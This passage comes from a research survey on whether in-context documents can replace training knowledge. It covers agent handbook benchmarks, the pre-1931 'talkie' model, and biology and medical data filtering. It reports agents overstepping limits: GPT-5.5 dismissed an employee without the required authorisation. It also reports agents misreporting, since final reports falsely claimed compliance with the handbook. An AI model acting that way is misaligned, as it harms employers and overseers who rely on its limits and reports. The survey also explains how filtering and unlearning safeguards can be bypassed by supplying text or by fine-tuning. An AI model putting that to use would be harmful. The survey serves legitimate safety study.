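*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that comes much closer to ordinary office work. It puts agents into ten fictional companies with email, chat, calendars and spreadsheets. Each of the 65 tasks comes with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and a short request, such as to deal with today's email according to the handbook. To stop models from relying on memory, the researchers altered names, limits and deadlines in the handbook for every task. Programs check 824 criteria in all, 28% of which concern things the agent must not do.

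An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. In June 2026 the best model passed 21.9% of attempts, and in July Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 is at 52.3% on the current leaderboard of Surge AI, the data company where Panavas and colleagues work. The test is the company's own, so independent figures would be better, but the criteria are program code that anyone can inspect. The company also released the tasks in a form that developers can train on, which may account for part of the rise, though a rise from 22% to 52% in a few months is hard to explain by such training alone.

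Panavas and colleagues read failed attempts and found that the agents had usually found the right rule and understood it, then acted against it. Most of the failures therefore didn't fit the three kinds of error in RuleArena. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president, who is neither of them, emails the agent an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 did so in every attempt the team examined. In one of them, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 checked who had approved a $7,500 expense, found that it was the junior analyst who had spent the money, and then wrongly concluded that he was the financial controller. Nearly all the final reports claimed that the agent had followed the handbook, so they didn't help to catch these failures.

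These failures are serious for a company, but they are also evidence that an AI can get things done through institutions. GPT-5.5 ignored the handbook's instruction to wait for written authorisation before dismissing the employee, yet it completed every step of the dismissal. It filed the ticket, revoked access, requested the final pay, announced the departure and updated the staff list. A low score on this test therefore gives little reassurance about a domain-restricted system that finds a handbook. A separate score for the criteria about getting things done would be more useful for judging that risk. Just allowing a single missed criterion raises Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%.

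### Preparing tax returns

Tax preparation is a harder case because the client's papers matter as much as the law. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests the calculation of US returns, using data from Column Tax, a tax-software firm whose analysts had spent four years working on an engine for the same task. There was little public research before then, partly because few such engines exist and all of them belong to companies.

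Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax tests more than calculation, with 50 professional assignments, including individual returns, partnerships and estates, spread over 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's is 4.8%.

That is far below the 80% or more on LegalBench's tax amounts, where someone had already summarized the taxpayer's situation in a few sentences and chosen the part of the law that applied. In DAYJOB, an agent has to investigate the client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. A copy of the tax code would probably help only a little, because the hard part is knowing what to look for in the records, which people mostly learn from other clients' returns.

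## A model trained on pre-1931 text that learns some Python from examples

All the models in the experiments so far had learned a lot of related material in training, such as other languages or real law. Finding out how much this background matters requires a model trained without it.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come close to doing this for computer programming. Their 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works of that age are out of copyright in the United States. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers appeared in 1936 and Python in 1991. The training text should therefore contain none of the background to digital computing except writing about Charles Babbage's mechanical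 computers.

Levine's team also trained a comparison model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Most experiments lack such a matched pair. The match is imperfect because the FineWeb data covers much else from after 1930 besides Python, and its text did not come from scans.

### A hundred attempts at each problem

Levine and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result to check it. The researchers put some randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. They tested a series of model pairs, each with a modern model and a "vintage" model of the same design. "Vintage" is their word for a model trained only on historical text.

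Every model got 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them worked. If a model has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{solved}) = 1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of getting credit for the problem, and one that succeeds once in 1,000 has about a 10% chance. The measure is therefore good for detecting a very weak ability, which is what Levine's team wanted, but a high score doesn't mean the model is reliable. The measure also requires a way to pick out the one good attempt, which is easy for code, because a computer can run it, but much harder for a tax return.

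### A cipher and one changed character

In the example that Levine and colleagues print, the problem includes a complete function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. This is the part that does the work:

`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

Python's `ord` turns a character into a code number. For the letter *x*, subtracting the code for *a* gives its position in the alphabet, counting from zero, which is 23. Adding 5 makes 28, which is past the end of the alphabet, so `% 26` wraps it round to 2, the remainder after dividing by 26. The rest of the code turns position 2 back into a letter, *c*.

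The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It correctly wrote the same line with `- 5` in place of `+ 5`. For *c*, 2 minus 5 is −3, Python gives the remainder as 23, and the answer is *x* again.

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the evidence is weak. The model had to reverse one of the line's three plus or minus signs, and reversing either of the others would have given a wrong answer or an error. A model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would therefore be right a third of the time, and this model had 100 attempts. The number of successful attempts would help distinguish understanding from guessing, but Levine's team doesn't report it.

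Whichever reading is right, the model could already have known that decoding a cipher reverses encoding, because people wrote about ciphers long before 1931. It needed the prompt for the Python notation, and in this case it could copy nearly all of that directly.

Every correct solution from a vintage model was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the context. The modern models did far better, but HumanEval's problems and answers are on the web and may have been in their training text. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale, though Levine and colleagues say there is a long way to go before the ability is notable.

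The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* nevertheless describes talkie as a vintage model that can do basic programming. The writer Robin Sloan asks whether a language model brought forward a hundred years can learn to program, and answers "no, it can't, not really" (Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*). Sloan seems closer to the truth. Levine's team also gives no score for the vintage models without the examples, so readers can't calculate how much the examples contributed. Some of the problems, like the cipher, contain working code of their own.

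### Why the vintage models did so badly

Size can't explain the gap between the vintage and modern models, because the models in each pair are equally large. It probably explains why the vintage scores are so low in absolute terms. Talkie scores 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, scores 48.8%. Talkie also learned from far fewer tokens than the roughly 1.5 trillion that another model needed before it began to apply Yang, Guo and colleagues' rules for word endings. The model and task were different there, but talkie may still be at the copying stage, and its successes look a lot like copying.

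Talkie isn't much good on its own period either. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives its chat version 22.6 on knowledge questions. A modern model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 7B, scores 25.5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 98.2. (The base version of talkie did best in every category when the test only compared how probable each model found the possible answers.)

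Scanning errors are a more serious candidate for explaining the difference on Python. All of talkie's text comes from paper, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "Emerald City" ends in a 4 and stray carets and brackets run through the sentences. In their controlled experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. I'm guessing, but the damage might be worse for programming than for ordinary prose, because a Python function fails if one bracket is out of place, and a model trained on bad scans has seen many meaningless brackets. But talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, so scanning errors probably don't explain most of the difference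 on Python.

The twin was also well ahead on tests of knowledge. When Levine's team removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, the gap roughly halved, so a good part of it came from things talkie had no chance to learn. Programming is an extreme case. In 1930 "string" usually meant cord, but the twin had read a lot of text in which it means a sequence of characters.

Sloan gives an example of a missing connection. He asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to George Boole's logic, and it replied that logic was independent of all electrical considerations. Claude Shannon showed in his master's thesis in the late 1930s that the two do correspond, and digital circuits depend on that correspondence. Sloan admits this wasn't a fair test. Most educated people in 1930 would probably have given the same answer, and a model that can't make Shannon's discovery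 might still follow an explanation of it.

The difference between old and modern English seems to be less of an obstacle for talkie. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite some of the HellaSwag items about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. The rewriting lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%, but talkie's score barely changed, going from 51.2% to 52.3%. Talkie can apparently read modern English about familiar things, so its trouble with HumanEval is more likely to come from the subject than from the style of the instructions.

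A later experiment points to the same conclusion. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a pseudonymous developer, ricdomolm, fine-tuned both talkie and its twin on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software. Each model then tried to fix real faults from open-source projects in the SWE-bench Verified test. Talkie solved 4.48% of them, or about 20 out of 446, and the twin solved 5.75%. If talkie's main problem had been bad scans or generally weaker reasoning, it would probably have stayed far behind after the same training. It seems more likely that talkie mainly lacked experience of code, which heavy training could supply but a few examples in a prompt could not. However, these are one developer's own figures, and both scores are so low that they might hide a larger difference in ability.

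The last explanation is about the prompt, in which Levine and colleagues gave the models examples but no manual. A reader who has never seen `%` has to work out what it does from one or two uses in a handful of random functions. Sloan points out that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without any trouble, but that person would presumably get a textbook, a computer to try things on and several weeks. A manual might have helped the models, as the right grammar rule did with Zhuang. It would have to be written for readers who have never used a computer, which Python textbooks are not, and a model as weak as talkie might still be unable to follow it.

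The Python result is therefore good evidence that a few examples don't make up for a missing field of knowledge in a model of this size. It is much weaker evidence about documents that explain the field from the beginning, and weaker still about larger models.

### The New Deal got through the filter

Talkie also has some knowledge of events after 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal measures. It misdated two of them, placing the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act in 1935 instead of 1933. (Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another.) The larger model also knows something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

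The team had filtered its text with a program that looks for words and phrases from after the cutoff. Later material can still get in when a library misdates a document or a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Luo's team found a subtler route with its own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913 but gave an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records often date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from decades later can pass a date filter. A scientific journal founded in 1900 could easily have carried articles on computers by 1960.

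Modern language models also influenced the chat version of talkie. Levine's team first trained it to converse using material from old reference books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during further training, and added synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the training with Sonnet as judge, the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in listicles.

Luo and colleagues measured how much had leaked by asking several historical models about 1,744 events. Talkie's chat version explained and correctly dated 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 later ones. When the right year wasn't required, it showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events, or about nine. These results are only partly reassuring, because the model also failed to explain and correctly date about two-thirds of the earlier events, so it may well have read about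 later events that it can't recall.

A leak would raise the score on the Python test, but the successes are so simple that it would explain little of them. Leaks are a more serious problem for anyone who filters training data by subject for safety, because facts got past even a cutoff date, which is about the simplest rule for deciding what a model may read.

### What talkie knows about business and law

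Talkie does not test ignorance of institutions, because its training text is full of court decisions, patents and newspapers, which together cover contracts, companies, banks and government departments extensively, as they stood in 1930. One of the books behind its conversational training is a letter-writing manual from 1900. Talkie would lack the concept of email, but an office clerk of the time would have been familiar with the rule that only two named people can authorise a dismissal.

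It would be more informative here to give talkie a modern staff handbook or an airline's policy and compare its performance with its twin's, but nobody seems to have tried this. If talkie did nearly as well, a general and rather dated understanding of institutions would be enough to make use of a current manual. A developer who wanted to prevent that would then have to remove old books from the training data as well as new ones.

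### Other historical models

Several teams have trained models on historical text, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of pre-1918 Polish text and models trained on it, lists Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does similar work for Classical Chinese. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and the others in Luo's comparison are smaller, so talkie is the strongest of that group. No one appears to have followed up the Python test on any of these models.

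In April, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. It doesn't seem to have come out by early October, and *Chronologic*, from September, still tests the 13-billion-parameter version. They also estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model like that would suit the experiment with a manual much better, because GPT-3 could already use an invented verb when given its definition, and any failures would be harder to attribute to small size than talkie's are.

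## Models with biology texts removed from training, tested with the texts supplied

Talkie lacked information about computers because of its training cutoff, and nobody seems to have tested it with a manual in context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed biology texts from the training data of some models, trained otherwise identical models with the texts included, and then supplied the missing information in context. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a document can replace withheld training.

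The subject was a specialised part of biology related to biological weapons. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to make open-weight models safer. They used fairly harmless background knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests. Users can extract much less about the subject if the model never learned it.

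### Removing the texts

The main training collection had about 410 million documents, so the filter had to be cheap. It worked in two stages:

1. A program checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.
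2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents that scored below a threshold went back in.

O'Brien's team used this filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

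On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but about half of those it flagged were harmless (42% on one test set and 56% on another). Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier in both phases.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in the final phase. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total. Since the design and settings were identical, any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the removed texts. A $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs.

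### What the filtered models still knew

To measure the remaining knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 questions with four options each. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. So O'Brien and colleagues had three other models choose answers without seeing the questions, and set aside the 405 questions that all three got right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

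| | All questions | Guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model beat random guessing by 18 points and the filtered ones by 9 or 10, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage. The team also ran a version in which the four options never appeared together, and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately. In that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, while the unfiltered one scored 36.3%.

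The second version is probably the better guide, because familiarity with the vocabulary seems to raise multiple-choice scores. O'Brien's team added biology papers that Claude had rewritten with false content, hoping to teach the models wrong answers. The filtered models' scores often went up instead, even though the papers contained little true information about the subject. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models better at spotting which option sounded right.

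Other abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the weakly filtered one 44.7%. On HellaSwag the filtered model was slightly ahead. The filtered models were therefore in a much better position than talkie was with Python. They had missed one specialised area but had read plenty of scientific English and presumably a good deal of general biology, since the researchers tried to keep common words off the list.

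### The same questions with and without the abstract

WMDP-Bio doesn't come with a passage for each question, so the team built a second test from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the withheld subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each abstract. The models answered each question both without its abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, reports that the filtered model scored near chance on the closed-book test but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test, where the prompt included the right abstract.

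This experiment has all three scores needed to calculate the substitution measure from the first section. O'Brien and colleagues published the results as a bar chart without exact figures, so the percentage can't be calculated precisely, but it is very likely above 100%. The unfiltered model must have done better with the abstract than from memory, and the filtered model with the abstract scored nearly as high as the unfiltered model with the abstract. The filtered model with the abstract therefore probably beat the unfiltered model working from memory.

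### A test of reading

The supplied passages contained the answers, so a figure above 100% does not show that the model learned a field from the documents. The instructions to Claude required each question's answer to be in the paper, and O'Brien's team wanted questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in hand. EleutherAI likewise compares the open-book test to a search system that always finds the right page, with nothing misleading on it.

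The instructions also asked for a challenging, PhD-level question that required "solid background knowledge", which is hard to reconcile with asking for a trivial one. Most of the questions were probably closer to trivial, since small models without much of that background did well.

As with the landing fee at Veldra, the document states a fact and the model finds it. This shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading about the withheld subject. It gives little evidence about whether the model could work out something the abstract doesn't state, or plan a long task in which nobody has selected the relevant page.

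The filtered model scored slightly below the unfiltered one even when the supplied text contained the answer, which is a small sign that background knowledge still matters. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the context. If so, the gap should widen on questions that require more than finding a sentence in the text, but this experiment can't show by how much.

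A harder test would also be difficult for these models. They were trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, the same length as GPT-3's window, which is too short for most handbooks. They also didn't go through the usual separate stage of training in following instructions, although about a fifth of the text in their final training phase was instruction-following text. Someone could still give them a page that explains a principle and ask about a case the page doesn't mention. The models are public, so this would cost little compared with training them.

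*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) separates facts from reading much further by training models on anonymised text, so that they learn language but remember few facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model answered 40.3% of questions correctly without a text to consult, and its anonymised counterpart answered 3.8%. When given a passage to answer from, the anonymised models judged their own reliability better, with a typical gap of 9.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 12.8 for ordinary models. So a model can apparently know almost no facts about particular people and places and still use a text sensibly. The anonymised models did still learn ordinary words and how sentences fit together, though, and filtering out a whole subject might remove some of that too.

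### Why removal can't prevent relearning

The open-book result fits an argument made a year earlier in *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), that removing knowledge from a model doesn't remove its ability to use that knowledge when someone supplies it. The paper is mainly about unlearning, which means methods that try to make a trained model forget something. The argument also applies to filtering the training data, because the best unlearning could do is produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the material.

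They illustrate it with animals. Suppose a model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It builds other concepts from these:

- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail
- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped
- a zebra is big and striped, and gallops

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model so that it can't reason about tigers. The model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, and the developer can't remove that knowledge without damaging what the model knows about zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

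In their notation, $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the model after removal, and $\hat{X}$ stands for inputs about the removed subject. The claim is that some prompt exists for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which checks what goes into a model and what comes out. They expect those checks to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

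The conceptual argument is convincing within its scope, but the paper contains no experiments. It shows that a suitable prompt may exist, but not how long that prompt has to be or how well a real model would use it. The tiger is an easy case because one sentence connects it to things the model already knows.

Removing a whole field would leave a bigger gap. Suppose every term in the field rests on three others, and the developer has removed four layers of them. Restoring the top concept could then take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 definitions. These would fit on a couple of pages, but using them together is harder. GPT-3 made mistakes with invented statutes only two or three layers deep. Talkie had the logic and arithmetic that Python is built on, but had almost no success with the language when given examples. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from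 descriptions alone.

The strength of their argument therefore depends on how much related knowledge remains after filtering. The filtered biology models still had nearly all the knowledge related to the missing subject, so they resemble the tiger case.

### Filtering single words instead of whole documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either drop a useful page because of one unwanted paragraph or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by removing individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove, again as a harmless stand-in, and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology.

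A classifier with 224 million parameters labelled each token as medical or not. It read the text on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and it was meant to catch phrases as well as keywords. In "insert the catheter", for example, all three words should count as medical. Rathi and Radford then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways:

- With masking, the model reads the medical tokens during training but gets no practice in predicting them.
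- With removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how badly each one predicted medical articles. To express the damage, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. If the filtered model used an amount $C$ and an unfiltered one reaches the same level with only $C'$, then

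$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the model with tokens removed was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but lost only a little on biology and nothing noticeable on other subjects. Its free-form answers were sometimes fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

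Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging for filtering large models, but 1.8 billion parameters is still very small, and the trend may not continue at a hundred times that size.

These tests were all closed-book, so they don't show how the models would perform with a medical handbook. The difference between masking and removal might matter a lot there. A model trained with masking has learned to predict ordinary words that follow medical text, which seems like useful practice for working from a handbook. Rathi and Radford warn that masking may let a model form internal representations of the medical tokens. When they trained the models further on medical text, the masked model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the removal model to catch up with the unfiltered one. An open-book comparison of masking and removal would be very informative.

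### French in a model trained on English

Rathi and Radford chose to filter tokens partly because of a surprising result with OpenAI's GPT-2, a project Alec Radford also led. His team trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model showed some basic French when given suitable material in its context.

The training text did contain French, in small fragments inside English pages, so this is not a clear case of a document replacing training. In one fragment, a writer says he isn't the cleverest man in the world and adds in French, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that classifies whole documents would keep that page, since nearly all of it is English.

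Fragments like this can teach a model more than their length suggests. The sentence names the language and comes with an English remark of similar meaning, so it works rather like one of the parallel examples that accounted for most of the improvement on Kalamang. GPT-2 had probably learned a little French from many such sentences, and the prompt led it to use what it had learned. In the first section's terms, this is closer to recognising a task than to learning one.

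The French result is therefore mainly evidence about filters. A model can gain a weak grasp of a subject from fragments that a document filter leaves in, just as talkie learned of the New Deal despite its cutoff date. This learning also makes it harder to be sure that a "restricted" model really is restricted, because a closed-book test may not be sensitive enough to detect it.

### What filtering still achieves

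The usual reply to these objections is that filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, even if someone can still supply it in context. In a University of Oxford announcement of the study, Stephen Casper made a strong form of this claim, saying the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

That claim is stronger than the results support. The filtered models did learn the withheld subject from further training, but slowly. After 300 million tokens of relevant text they still scored below the unfiltered model, while earlier safeguards had failed after far less training. This is an advantage over unlearning, which developers apply to a model that already has the knowledge. But in its own post, EleutherAI describes the effect as resistance and doesn't expect filtering to hold against an unlimited amount of good data. The open-book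 test also shows that the model needs no further training if someone supplies the relevant text in its prompt.

Later work suggests that developers can make relearning even slower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text and also suppressed the subject at intervals during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. This result again concerns knowledge in the weights and does not address the problem of supplied documents.

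Keeping knowledge out of the weights still has practical value, because someone then has to find the text and supply it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a page can usually read it without the model's help, so the model adds little danger in that case. This argument is fair for a single page, but it is weaker when the hard part is combining hundreds of pages, and it doesn't apply to an AI that searches on its own.

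A company that runs the model on its own servers gains more, because it can control what enters the context. O'Brien's team suggests that such a company could give only trusted users access to a database on a sensitive subject, and leave everyone else with a model that knows little about it. Nobody can enforce this restriction once the weights are public. The team found that none of the safeguards they tested was sufficient alone, and they recommend combining several.

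Token filtering might make one of those layers easier to add. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed declined twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and wasn't noticeably more likely to decline ordinary ones. It seems to have learned to refuse when a question was full of words it hadn't trained on. The model trained with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

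Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic text from training, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. If so, filtering should work better on the filing rules of a company registry than on bargaining, because bargaining appears in novels, news and family anecdotes.

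Most of this work has removed natural science or medicine. One exception is a small-scale experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which trained models on Wikipedia with "Military and Warfare" as the unwanted category. The method tries to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training so that developers can remove that part afterwards. When compared at equal performance on the subjects to be kept, the resulting model was worse at military text than models trained with either a weak or a strict filter. The method uses computation less efficiently, so the model ended up somewhat worse on those other subjects. The trends were much the same as for removing biology, even though warfare is closely tied to history, biography and transport. This is some evidence that developers can also remove knowledge of human affairs, though the comparison measures only what the models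 can predict without a document.

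## The same facts given in context and given in training

O'Brien's filtered models answered questions well when given an abstract in context, but learned the same field only slowly from further training. Those two results come from different texts and different tests, so they don't show whether a model uses a fact better when it is in context or when it was learned in training. Answering that requires giving a model the same statements in context and, separately, as fine-tuning data, then asking questions that go beyond repeating them.

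Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in context and through finetuning. They used invented facts, so pretraining couldn't supply the answers. They counted a question as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

### Who directed "A Journey Through Time"?

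One set of facts, which Berglund and colleagues had written for an earlier study, describes fictional celebrities. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always comes first in the training text. The test reverses the order, giving the description and asking for the name. A person who knows one direction nearly always knows the other, but a model can easily learn just one:

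1. Fine-tuning on the sentence about Barrington adjusts the weights so that the description becomes more likely after the name. It raises $P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$.
2. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" depends on $P(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$. The training never practised this direction, and raising the first probability needn't raise the second.
3. If the sentence is in the context instead, the model can look it up. Attention has already carried information about "Daphne Barrington" forward to the words of the film's title, so a head that finds the title in the document can pick up the name there.

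With the whole set in its context, Gemini got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning on the same set, it got almost none right, which is worse than the original model, which scored near chance (about 25% with four names to choose from). The set includes a second group of celebrities whose names also appear after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always picked names it had seen in that position, regardless of the question. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects this bias and understates how much the model had learned about Barrington.

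Lampinen told VentureBeat that the results have clear implications for fine-tuning a model on a company's own information. Suppose a handbook includes the sentence "The finance director approves expenses over $5,000." A model fine-tuned on that sentence might complete it correctly but still fail when an employee asks who approves a $6,000 expense.

### Femps, gruds and syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues also wrote facts using nonsense words. One set has 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model has to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another has 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.", from which the model should conclude that all troff are yomp.

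The richest set covers 110 real categories of animals and objects and keeps the true relations between them, but nonsense words replace every noun, verb and adjective. Dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". About 2,200 short articles, written a bit like Wikipedia, state the facts. A model given the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. For the hardest questions, the only fact the articles give about a category is which larger category it belongs to, and the model has to infer everything else.

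The team presents the results as bar charts and describes them as follows. The last column is a remedy that the next subsection explains.

| Test | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in context | Fine-tuned on the facts and their consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Lowest | Noticeably better | Better still |
| Separate syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
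| Animals and objects: reversals | Above chance | Substantially better | Substantially better than plain fine-tuning |
| Animals and objects: one stated fact | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

Models generally did better with the facts in context than with the facts learned in training, but the third row weakens the case against training. There, trained models had some success with reversals because each fact belonged to a connected body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, and can use that to conclude that eagles are birds. Pretraining on a real subject is much more like this than like the list of celebrities, because books and articles repeat a fact in many forms and surround it with related ones. The experiments therefore show that having a document in context beats brief, repetitive fine-tuning on the same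 document, but not that it beats extensive training on the subject.

The last row suggests that documents also have a limit. The single-fact questions lack most of the incidental cues that might help with the others, and on these questions the context gave little advantage. Much the same problem arises with a newly defined legal category that a statute mentions once and places under a familiar heading.

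Longer contexts also interfered with the model's answers. Partly for this reason, and partly because the documents overlapped, the team gave the model only an eighth of them at a time on the largest sets. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some questions, including syllogisms, with the facts in its context than after fine-tuning on them.

The results for procedures were slightly different. The team invented a transformation of formulas that resembles taking a derivative, in which $35^x$ becomes $x^{35}$ and "sin" becomes "meep", with further rules for products. The models had to work out the rules from examples. Giving the examples in context generally worked better when there were few of them, but as the number grew, fine-tuning kept improving while the in-context score hardly moved. If institutional work is mostly practised procedure, a few worked examples in a prompt could be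 a good start but a poor substitute for training on thousands.

### Writing out the consequences before training

Since the model can draw inferences from documents in its context, Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on such inferences together with the original text. To produce the inferences, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole collection and asked for everything that followed from combining one document with the rest.

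On the questions about celebrities, adding the new training text raised fine-tuning performance from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. On the questions about animals and objects, fine-tuning with the new text often did better than in-context learning. The new text contained only facts that the documents already implied, but it stated them in the direction the questions required.

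Lack of space in the weights doesn't seem to be what holds plain fine-tuning back. Chlon and Huang derive an upper limit on what a fully fine-tuned model can store. Let $D$ be the new data, $D_0$ the pretraining data and $\theta$ the finished weights, with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each. If the new data are independent of the old, then

$$I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; D_0) \le bP$$

where $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the weights hold about each. Old and new knowledge share one budget, but the budget is large. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits has 16 gigabytes, and a 500-page grammar takes up a few megabytes at most. Pretraining may have used much of the budget already, but it's hard to believe that a hundred sentences about femps and glon wouldn't fit. The trouble is more likely to be that the model can't get at what it has stored.

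### Seventy-five pieces of invented news

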